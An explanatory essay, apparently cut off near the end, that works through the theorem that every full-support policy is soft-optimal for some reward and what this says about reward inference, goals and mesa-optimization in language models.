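# Every full-support policy is soft-optimal for some reward: what this shows about goals and learned optimization

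## What does it mean to call a policy soft-optimal?

Soft optimality is a concept from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how systems learn to collect reward through their actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is soft-optimal for a reward if no other policy achieves a higher total of expected reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Large language models fit this description. At each step, the model computes a number, the logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, pointed out that one can always read these logits as the values a soft-optimal agent would place on its options under some reward. But this is also true of an untrained network with random weights. So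 it is unclear what we learn about a system by calling its policy soft-optimal, and whether soft optimality has anything to do with goals.

### Decisions with and without a bonus for randomness

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) sets out for finitely many states and actions. At each step, the system is in a state s and takes an action a. The transition rule P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s'. The reward r(s,a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s, and the word "reward" doesn't imply pleasure or desire. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, so a reward of 1 three steps away counts as γ³ now. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

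A policy is optimal in the ordinary sense if it maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it takes one fixed action in each state, because the value of a random choice is the average of its actions' values, and an average never exceeds its largest member. A random choice is therefore optimal only if all the actions it might select are tied for best. A policy with full support gives every action in every state a probability above zero, so it can be optimal only if all actions in each state are equally good in the long run, as they are under a constant reward. For a language model, this would leave only rewards under which sensible text and gibberish have the same value.

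Adding entropy to the objective changes the picture. The entropy of the choice in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

with the sum running over actions. It is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n actions are equally likely. The entropy-regularized objective is then

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

with the sum running over time steps t. The temperature λ, a positive number, sets the exchange rate between reward and randomness. A soft-optimal policy is one that maximizes this quantity. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the term in the same sense, with a "rationality parameter" β that corresponds to 1/λ.

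*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) collects the different reasons that led researchers to this objective. Some wanted a learning agent to keep exploring. Others wanted to smooth out the abrupt "take the best action" step so that their algorithms would converge, or to make a policy less sensitive to noisy estimates of value. Another line of work derives the objective from probabilistic inference. All of these lead to the same equations, so calling a policy "soft-optimal" does not explain why it is random. A policy can satisfy the equations even if no part of the system, and no one who built it, ever traded reward against entropy.

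### The soft Bellman equations

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, describe the solution with two functions. The soft Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected future reward plus entropy bonus after taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally from then on. It includes the immediate reward for a. The soft value, V(s), is the corresponding total from state s before the choice of action, so it also includes the entropy bonus for that choice. For a finite set of actions the two functions and the policy satisfy

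Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

If a state has two actions, left and right, with Q(s,left) = 2, Q(s,right) = 1 and λ = 1, then the sum of exponentials is 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and V(s) is its logarithm, 2.31. The probability of left is exp(2 − 2.31), or about 0.73, and the probability of right is about 0.27. Subtracting V(s) in the exponent makes the probabilities add up to one.

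The state is worth 2.31, although its best action is worth only 2, because the state's value includes the entropy bonus. Always going left earns 2 and no entropy. Tossing a fair coin earns 1.5 on average plus an entropy of 0.69, which makes 2.19. The soft-optimal mixture earns 1.73 plus 0.58, which makes 2.31, matching the formula for V. Any other mixture falls short of this maximum by exactly λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the soft-optimal one. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Each reward therefore has exactly one soft-optimal policy, whereas ordinary optimality can leave several policies tied.

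The temperature λ controls how much the gap between 2 and 1 matters. At λ = 0.1, left is about 22,000 times as likely as right, and V(s) is barely above 2. At λ = 10, the split is roughly 52 to 48, and V(s) rises to 8.44, of which about 6.92 is the entropy bonus. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) notes that the log-sum-exp formula always lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus λ log n, for n actions. As λ shrinks towards zero, these bounds meet and the soft equations become the ordinary Bellman equations, in which a state is worth as much as its best action. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that if several actions tie for best, the policy approaches an even split among them.

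The entropy bonus counts for future choices as well as the present one. Suppose that two actions, stop and continue, each give a reward of 1. Stopping ends the process. Continuing leads to a state with two actions, each of which gives no reward and ends the process. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that later state has a soft value of log 2, about 0.69, because it offers a choice. Continuing is therefore worth 1.62 against 1 for stopping, and the soft-optimal policy continues 65% of the time. An observer who ignored future entropy would wrongly infer that the reward favours continuing. Haarnoja and colleagues draw the same contrast with an older method, Boltzmann exploration, which randomizes at the current step without aiming for states that allow more randomness later, and so would stop half the time in this example.

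However bad an action is, a soft-optimal policy never rules it out. The formula for π shows this directly, since an exponential is always positive. The objective gives a more intuitive reason: entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero, so the first sliver of probability for even a terrible action gains more in bonus than it loses in reward. (This assumes that its Q is finite.)

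### Text generation as a decision process

To apply these ideas to a language model, we have to define its states and actions. Rafailov and colleagues use what may be called the token decision process. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so it is deterministic. A special end-of-text token leads to a terminal state with no further reward. Work on language models usually omits the discount factor, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. This causes no problems as long as the text ends.

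The model's policy is a softmax of its logits. If l(s,a) is the logit of token a after text s, and λ is the sampling temperature, then the probability of a is exp(l(s,a)/λ) divided by the sum of the same expression over the vocabulary. This is the soft-optimal formula with l in place of Q, and λ times the logarithm of the denominator in place of V. The match does not depend on how the network was trained.

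Full support also comes from the softmax function rather than from training. The exponential of any finite logit is positive, so softmax gives every token a positive probability, at least in exact arithmetic. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats this as a drawback for applications that call for sparse probabilities, and proposes sparsemax, which can return exact zeros. A designer who switched to sparsemax would lose full support without changing anything else in the network.

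Whether a policy has full support depends on the sampling rule as well as the network. Changing the temperature rescales the probabilities but keeps them all positive, whereas two common methods set the lowest ones to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how much this removes by running human-written text through five open models. With k = 10, about 18% of the tokens people had written could not have been sampled. With k = 50, or with p = 0.9, about 8% could not. Many deployed systems lack full support. The exact soft-optimal reading applies to plain softmax sampling at a positive temperature.

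That still covers networks that have learned almost nothing. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports that a small language model's next-token distribution at its first training checkpoint had 98.3% of the maximum possible entropy, which is close to picking at random from 8,192 tokens. But even an untrained network can rank one token first far more often than chance. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained networks and recorded which token ranked first. In a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first for 10.2% of the longest sequences, compared with about 0.002% if first place were spread evenly over the roughly 50,000 tokens. A different random seed produced a different top token. The effect was far weaker in a small network modelled on LLaMA-2. The two findings are compatible because a token needs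 only a slightly higher probability than the others to rank first. If we read the logits as soft Q-values, the GPT-2-style network's top token is the most valuable one to write in about a tenth of these contexts, only because of the random initial weights.

### Fit, goal and internal search

To call a policy soft-optimal for some reward is to say that the reward fits the policy's behaviour, which is a fairly weak claim. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that heads towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. A reward of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, with a temperature of about 1.44, reproduces this behaviour exactly. Checking this takes only arithmetic on the probabilities, not knowledge of the mouse's brain or of what the mouse would do in another maze. Cao and colleagues proved that every policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward.

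Saying that the mouse has the goal of getting the cheese means more than saying that a reward fits its behaviour, though researchers disagree about what more it means. MacDermott and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. They therefore measure goal-directedness by how well a utility function (a scoring of outcomes) predicts behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, looking for it is indistinguishable from wandering at random. But even if goals are only useful descriptions, fitting a reward to behaviour is not the same as finding a goal, because a reward can fit perfectly without being a useful description.

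Behaviour can also be ambiguous in practice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small grids towards a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. We cannot tell from the moves alone whether this was a second goal or a habit from training text in which keys tend to matter. Partly for such reasons, the researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to decode information from a network's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves.

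The claim that a network searches internally is about the algorithm it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. On this definition, input-output behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search, although the person who designed it did.

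Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches over a network's weights for ones that score well on the training objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective of its own search the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the training objective, so the mesa-objective can differ from it. A network can also perform well in training without being an optimizer, in which case it has no mesa-objective.

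*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) would recover. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, such as a reward of 1 for doing what the brick does and 0 for anything else. The reward for which a policy is soft-optimal is a behavioural objective, and finding one doesn't show whether a mesa-objective produces the behaviour.

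A system may also have goals without internal search, or internal search without goals. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they concede that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this. They describe plants as mostly running heuristics that evolution selected. For example, it is easy to predict how a young sunflower will turn with the sun by treating it as seeking light, even though it doesn't compare plans.

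## Why is every full-support policy soft-optimal for some reward?

We can find a fitting reward by running the soft-optimal formula backwards. The formula is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

So anyone who knows a soft-optimal policy, its soft values and the transition rule can work out the reward by arithmetic. An observer who sees only behaviour doesn't know V, and might expect that only a few candidates for V would be consistent with a given policy. In fact every candidate is consistent, which is the main theorem of Cao and colleagues. Take a finite Markov decision process with a discount γ below 1 and a temperature λ. Take any policy π with full support, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then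 the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value, and no other reward has both.

The proof assumes only that the policy's probabilities are positive and sum to one, so it applies to a trained network as well as to a table of random probabilities. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), the log-probability reward.

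### Proof by substitution

Suppose that the value of each next state is v(s'). The last term of the reward then cancels the discounted value of the next state, so

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

Putting this Q into the formula for the soft value gives

λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s).

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero. So v solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward. The corresponding policy is exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), which equals π(a|s).

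This would not be enough if the equations had a second solution, because the true soft value might be that one instead. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, ruled that out for a broad family of regularized problems. The argument uses an operation that takes a guess about the value of every state, computes Q from it, and returns the log-sum-exp of Q in each state. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, their Q-values differ by at most γd. Log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so the outputs also differ by at most γd. A solution of the soft Bellman equations is a guess that the operation returns unchanged. If the largest gap between two solutions is d, then d is at most γd, and since γ is below 1, d must be zero. Geist and colleagues also proved that the policy computed from this solution does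 at least as well as any other from every starting state, and that it is the only optimal policy.

Cao and colleagues prove uniqueness differently. They consider the states where a rival solution exceeds v by the most and by the least. They then show that both gaps are zero using Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of an exponential with the exponential of the average. This argument also needs γ < 1.

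With γ = 1, the usual choice for text generation, neither argument works. But if the text has to end within some maximum length, we can work backwards from the end. The value after the end is zero, which determines the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the result for the log-probability reward by this kind of backward induction, and Cao and colleagues give the version with a general v. The only difference from the discounted case is that v must equal the terminal reward at the end of the process, so we can't choose it freely there.

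### One spare number per state

Counting parameters makes the theorem less surprising. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy also lists nk probabilities, but they sum to one in each state, so only n(k−1) are independent. That leaves n numbers that the policy doesn't determine, which are the values v(s). *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the freedom that remains after observing a single agent for any length of time.

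The extra term v(s) − γ E[v(s')] is known as potential shaping. It doesn't affect behaviour because it adds up to the same total whatever the agent does. Along any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these terms is, on average,

v(s₀) − γ v(s₁) + γ v(s₁) − γ² v(s₂) + γ² v(s₂) − …

and everything cancels except v(s₀). Every policy that starts from s₀ gains exactly v(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the same fact geometrically. They represent each policy by a point that lists how often it takes each action in each state. The shaping directions are perpendicular to the set of all such points, so moving the reward along them changes no difference in score between two policies.

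For a fixed temperature, discount and transition rule, shaping is the only change of reward that leaves a soft-optimal policy exactly as it was. Shaping preserves ordinary optimal policies too, but so do many other changes. For example, if one action is the unique best choice in a state that the agent visits only once, we can raise its reward by any amount without changing the optimal policy in that state. With an entropy bonus, the same change would make the action more probable. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* also characterizes shaping as the only change that preserves a soft-optimal policy, for processes with a continuum of states.

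### The log-probability reward sets a matching task

For v = 0 there is another proof, which doesn't use the Bellman equations and gives a better sense of what the reward asks for. Let μ be any policy, and score it on the reward λ log π(a|s) plus the entropy bonus. The entropy of μ in a state is the average of −log μ(a|s) over its actions, so the total score is

E[ Σ γᵗ ( λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − λ log μ(aₜ|sₜ) ) ] = −λ E[ Σ γᵗ KL( μ(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|sₜ) ) ],

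where both expectations run over the states that μ itself visits, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since this divergence is positive unless the two distributions match, π scores zero, and any policy that departs from π in a state it reaches scores less than zero.

The task this reward defines is to behave like π. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained their solution by looking for a reward that would turn the learning problem into one of minimizing the distance to a given policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that a similar identity holds for every reward: in a process of fixed length, a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals the temperature times its expected divergence from the soft-optimal policy. So soft optimization amounts to matching some target policy, whatever the reward is. Finding that target usually requires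 solving the soft Bellman equations, but it can be read directly from the log-probability reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the log-probability reward "myopic". Every state has a soft value of zero under this reward, so the states an action leads to add nothing to its value, and Q(s,a) equals the immediate reward. This holds even if the policy came from a system that plans far ahead. Suppose a chess program considers many future positions and then samples its move from a full-support policy that favours good moves. Under that policy's log-probability reward, the value of a move still doesn't depend on the positions that follow. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic agent, because they take the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. The theorem implies that a full-support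 policy's behaviour in a single environment can never contradict this assumption.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, if log-probabilities are bounded, fitting a policy by maximum likelihood (choosing the policy in some class that makes the observed actions most likely) is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of the policies in that class. Fitting a policy this way therefore also infers a reward, but that reward contains no information beyond the fitted policy.

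### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a tiny language model writes texts of exactly two tokens, each either A or B. It starts with A with probability 0.8 and with B with probability 0.2. After A, it writes A or B with equal probability. After B, it writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The temperature is 1 and there is no discounting. The table gives two rewards for which this policy is soft-optimal. One is the log-probability reward, and the other comes from setting v = 5 for the state where the text so far is B and v = 0 everywhere else.

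| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Reward with v = 0 | Reward with v = 5 after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| none | B | 0.2 | −1.609 | −6.609 |
| A | A | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| A | B | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| B | A | 0.9 | −0.105 | 4.895 |
| B | B | 0.1 | −2.303 | 2.697 |

We can check the last column by working backward. After B, the two rewards are 4.895 and 2.697, and no further value follows. Their exponentials, 133.6 and 14.8, sum to 148.4, so the soft value after B is log 148.4, or 5, as intended. The probability of writing A next is therefore exp(4.895 − 5), or 0.9. At the start of the text, writing B earns −6.609 and leads to a state worth 5, so its Q-value is −1.609. Writing A earns −0.223 and leads to a state worth 0, so its Q-value is −0.223. These are the same Q-values as under the log-probability reward, so the model again writes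 A first with probability 0.8.

Someone who saw only the last column might say that the model hates to start with B but finds whatever follows B very rewarding. From the column before it, they might say that the model mildly prefers to start with A and that its second token is never worth anything. Both rewards fit the behaviour exactly and give each text the same total, differing only in when the model receives it. For example, the text BA earns a total of about −1.71 under either reward, which is the logarithm of its probability, 0.18.

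In this example the model makes a choice in three states, so there are six rewards and three independent probabilities. That leaves three free numbers, which are the values at the start, after A and after B. Changing the value at the start changes the total reward of every text by the same amount.

The example also shows that the log-probability reward makes the model's policy optimal only when combined with the entropy bonus. Under this reward, always writing AA earns −0.223 − 0.693, or −0.916. The model's policy earns less on average, −1.120, because it sometimes writes less probable texts. But it also receives an entropy bonus of 1.120, which brings its score to exactly zero. Always writing AA gets no bonus, so its score stays at −0.916. Without the bonus, the best policies would be those that write only AA or AB, the two most probable texts, and the model's policy would no longer be optimal.

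### Why a constant reward no longer fits everything

Rationalizing behaviour, which means supplying a reward for which it is optimal, is much easier without an entropy bonus. A constant reward then makes every policy optimal, at least in a process that never ends or always lasts the same length of time. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning regard this as a degenerate solution, and Jeon and colleagues list avoiding it as a reason to add a regularizer.

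The entropy bonus removes the degeneracy. In the two-token example, a constant reward has one soft-optimal policy, which is to toss a fair coin for each token. The model in the table doesn't do this, so a constant reward doesn't fit it. More generally, each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy, but every full-support policy is soft-optimal for infinitely many rewards.

The claim that a policy is soft-optimal for a particular reward can be demanding if someone names the reward before looking at the policy, since almost every policy would fail the test. But any policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward. In the ordinary setting, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, whereas in the soft setting each policy needs its own reward, which we can get by taking the logarithm of the policy.

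### Policies that never take some actions

The theorem requires full support because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. At temperature 1, a token with probability one in a million gets a log-probability reward of −13.8, and a token with probability one in a trillion gets −27.6. A token with probability zero would need a reward of minus infinity. Shaping can't make that reward finite, because it can only add finite numbers.

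No finite reward can make a policy that excludes some actions soft-optimal, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. The exact result therefore doesn't cover greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. It covers top-k and top-p sampling only when their cut-offs keep the whole vocabulary.

These policies can be limits of soft-optimal ones. If a token's Q is 20 below the best token's, then at temperature 1 it is about two billionths as likely to be sampled. Even 50,000 such tokens together would come up at most about once in 10,000 draws. So a large finite penalty approximates top-k sampling so closely that an observer would need a lot of text to notice the difference.

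We could also remove the excluded tokens from the available actions and apply the theorem to the rest. This is mathematically sound, but the available actions would then depend on the model's own probabilities, so part of the behaviour we wanted to explain by a reward would become part of the environment.

Under ordinary optimality, by contrast, an optimal policy can give tokens zero probability. A reward of 0 for the top-ranked token and −1 for every other token makes greedy decoding the unique optimal policy. A reward of 0 for the k permitted tokens and −1 for the rest makes top-k sampling optimal, but every other way of choosing among the permitted tokens is also optimal, including always taking the least likely one. We can therefore fit truncated sampling exactly without an entropy bonus or approximate it closely with one, but in the exact fit the reward no longer determines the probabilities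 of the permitted tokens.

### Policies with memory

The theorem also assumes that the action probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose a cleaning robot turns left or right each time it reaches a certain wall, and with probability 0.9 it turns the opposite way from last time. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward makes this behaviour soft-optimal. The soft-optimal policy for any reward is unique and depends only on the state, so it gives the same probabilities on every visit. Cao and colleagues note that an agent in this setting loses nothing by ignoring its history. The robot turns left half the time on average, and a reward can reproduce that average but not the tendency to alternate.

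The theorem applies if the state includes the robot's last turn. The log-probability reward is then −0.105 for alternating and −2.303 for repeating the last turn. In principle, this works for any policy if the state includes the whole history.

The token decision process already works this way, because its state is the entire text so far. This also covers a model that reads only the last few thousand tokens, since those tokens are part of the state. If the sampling rule depended on something outside the text, such as the time of day, the state would have to include that too.

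The drawback of enlarging the state is the number of separate values the reward can then take. The model never returns to an earlier state during a single generation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens, and the reward can take a separate value for every continuation of each one. The theorem depends on being able to set the reward separately for each state and action. Cao and colleagues point out that if a process has a fixed length and the reward must be the same function at every time step, no reward may fit a given policy.

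### Other bonuses for randomness

So far the bonus has been Shannon entropy, the measure defined in the previous section. Other measures of randomness lead to similar results. Geist and colleagues replace −λH with a general penalty Ω, a strongly convex function of the action probabilities in a state, and they show that every reward still has exactly one optimal policy. Jeon and colleagues found a matching reward for any given policy. Writing Ω′(a) for the rate at which the penalty grows with the probability of action a, evaluated at π, the reward is

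r(s,a) = Ω′(a) − Σ π(b|s) Ω′(b) + Ω(π(·|s)),

with the sum running over all actions b. Under this reward, the score of any policy μ is minus its expected discounted Bregman divergence from π. The Bregman divergence measures how far Ω at μ lies above the tangent to Ω at π, so for a strictly convex penalty it is zero only when the two policies agree. If Ω is −λ times Shannon entropy, the reward reduces to λ log π(a|s) and the divergence to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the same argument as for the log-probability reward, and it works because of the curvature of the penalty rather than any special property of the logarithm.

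A simple alternative is the penalty ½(Σ π(a|s)² − 1), which Geist and colleagues discuss as a form of negative Tsallis entropy. The reward is then π(a|s) − ½ Σ π(b|s)² − ½. For the first token in the example above, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are −0.04 for A and −0.64 for B, compared with log-probability rewards of −0.223 and −1.609. So the reward we attribute to a policy depends on which bonus for randomness we assume, and we can't determine which one is right from the behaviour in the example.

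With this penalty, zero probabilities no longer need infinite rewards. If the model always started with A, the formula would give rewards of 0 for A and −1 for B, and always choosing A would be the unique optimum. The optimal policy is now the sparsemax of the Q-values instead of their softmax, so there are rewards that exactly fit greedy decoding and top-k sampling. Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which bonuses allow zero probabilities. They write the bonus as the average of some function φ(x), where x is the probability of the chosen action, and look at the slope of xφ(x) as x approaches zero. For Shannon entropy the slope becomes infinite, which forces full support. If the slope stays finite, the optimal policy can give bad actions zero probability when the weight on the bonus is small enough compared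 with the differences in value. Their examples include functions not usually thought of as entropies, such as cos(θx) − cos(θ).

A finite slope also makes the reward harder to recover. When the model always starts with A, a reward of −1 for B is enough to exclude B, but so is −2 or −1,000, and these rewards differ by more than shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a regularizer "steep" if its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. For steep regularizers, including Shannon entropy, all the rewards that fit a policy in a given environment differ only by shaping. Steepness also forces the optimal policy to have full support, so under a regularizer that limits the ambiguity to shaping, no reward exactly fits a policy that rules out actions.

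## What does the policy leave undetermined?

Suppose we settle on Shannon entropy as the bonus for randomness and fix its weight λ. The policy then determines how much better one action is than another in the same state. Dividing the soft-optimal formula for action a by the one for action b and taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ).

If an agent chooses action a four times as often as action b, the soft Q-value of a exceeds that of b by λ log 4, or about 1.39λ. Most of the rest of the agent's description can change without changing its policy.

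### The value of each state

The equation only compares actions within the same state. By the theorem of the previous section, the soft value of a state can be any number, so we can describe the same agent as seeking a state or dreading it. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the Q-function, which combines immediate and future rewards. Someone who usually accepts dull jobs may enjoy the work or want the promotion that comes later, but how often they accept such jobs reflects only the combined value of both.

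In text generation without discounting, the policy does determine how complete texts for the same prompt compare in total reward. As in the two-token example, a text's total reward is λ times the logarithm of its probability, plus the soft value of the prompt, which is an arbitrary constant. We can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same question, but we can't tell whether the model earns more from one question than from another.

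### The discount factor

The theorem holds for every discount γ below 1. The same log-probability reward works for all of them, because γ only multiplies soft values, which are all zero. An agent with γ = 0, which ignores the future, and an agent with γ = 0.99 therefore have the same policy under this reward.

For other rewards, we can turn a far-sighted agent into a short-sighted one by using its soft Q-function as the immediate reward. In the earlier example of stopping and continuing, both actions earned 1, and the agent continued 65% of the time because continuing led to a further choice. An agent with γ = 0 that earns 1.62 for continuing and 1 for stopping also continues 65% of the time. Someone watching these choices can't tell whether the agent values the later choice or finds continuing rewarding in itself.

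The discount can also change which outcomes count as better. If the two-token model of the previous section instead starts with A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the text AA has probability 0.30 and BA has probability 0.36. Under the log-probability reward without discounting, BA earns more in total, −1.02 against −1.20. With γ = 0.5, the second token counts half as much, and AA earns more, −0.86 against −0.97. Shaping can't reverse either ranking, because it adds the same amount to both texts.

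### Reward and temperature

Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number multiplies the whole objective by that number, so the same policy still maximizes it. The mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 fits a reward of +1 or −1 with a temperature of 1.44 and a reward of +100 or −100 with a temperature of 144 equally well.

So a policy can at most determine rewards in units of the temperature. This matters when we compare two agents. If a second mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.95, it may want the cheese more than the first mouse does, or it may want it less but act less randomly.

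### The baseline

With an entropy bonus and no reward, an agent chooses uniformly at random. We could assume a different default by penalizing the agent for departing from some reference policy π_ref, which must also have full support. The objective in each state is then the reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π_ref. Writing out the divergence gives

−λ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) ) = λ H(π(·|s)) + λ Σ π(a|s) log π_ref(a|s).

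The penalty is therefore the old entropy bonus plus an extra reward of λ log π_ref(a|s) for each action. Applying the theorem to the sum of this extra reward and r gives

r(s,a) = λ log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) build a simpler baseline into the definition of entropy. They measure entropy relative to a fixed weighting of the actions that is the same in every state. Equal weights give the usual log-probability reward, up to a constant.

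The table shows what the formula gives for an agent that chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, with λ = 1 and v = 0.

| Baseline probability of A | Baseline probability of B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.118 | 0.693 |

With the baseline of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward favours B, although the agent chooses A four times out of five, because the baseline would choose A even more often. When the baseline equals the policy, a reward of zero explains the policy. The entropy bonus had prevented a constant reward from explaining every policy, but a free choice of baseline makes this possible again.

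### The same finding in econometrics

Economists reached much the same conclusion decades earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice. These models describe people or firms that repeatedly choose among a few options while considering future consequences, for example whether to retire or enter a market. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) uses a version in which each option has a utility that depends on the observed state, plus a random shock that only the agent sees. The agent always takes the best option. If the shocks are independent draws from the type-1 extreme value distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the options' values, and the expected value of the best option is a log-sum-exp.

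These are the soft Bellman equations with λ = 1, though the agents in the model receive no bonus for randomness. The choices look random because the economist doesn't see the shocks. A softmax policy can therefore come from a strict maximizer that has information the observer lacks.

Economists call a model "identified" if unlimited data would determine its parameters. John Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are in general not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what an economist has to assume to identify them: a discount factor, a distribution for the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference option. Each set of assumptions leaves exactly one set of utilities for the other options that fits the data, and different assumptions give different utilities that fit equally well. The utility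 of the reference option in each state corresponds to the free number v(s), and the distribution of the shocks corresponds roughly to the choice of bonus.

Magnac and Thesmar also point to an earlier proof by Charles Manski that every dynamic model has a static counterpart, with a discount factor of zero, that fits the same choices. An economist who knows that the agents ignore the future, and who knows the distribution of the shocks, can work out the differences in utility between options from the choice frequencies, but this no longer works if the agents may care about the future. Given the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, the data still determine how two plans compare in value. One plan takes some option now and the reference option next time, and the other takes the reference option both times. Both continue optimally afterwards.

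Abbring and Daljord conclude more bluntly that, without further restrictions, no data on states and choices could falsify the model. They report that researchers usually set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95, or assume a functional form for utility that happens to determine it. They object that these assumptions often lack an economic justification, since estimated discount factors vary a great deal between populations and kinds of choice. They instead assume that certain utilities are equal, which narrows down the discount factors that fit the data.

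### Why the missing parts matter for prediction

None of this would matter to someone who only wanted to reproduce the observed behaviour, but economists wanted to predict behaviour under new policies, such as a subsidy or a change in retirement rules. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change systematically when their circumstances change, so a pattern fitted to old decisions can fail under a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite this "Lucas critique" to explain why finding some reward that fits is often not enough.

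The original two-token model, which starts with B 20% of the time, shows the problem. The previous section gave two rewards for it, the log-probability reward and one that makes the state after B worth 5. Suppose we add a bonus of 1 for starting with B. Under either reward, the model will start with B about 40% of the time if it re-optimizes, because the shaping terms still cancel.

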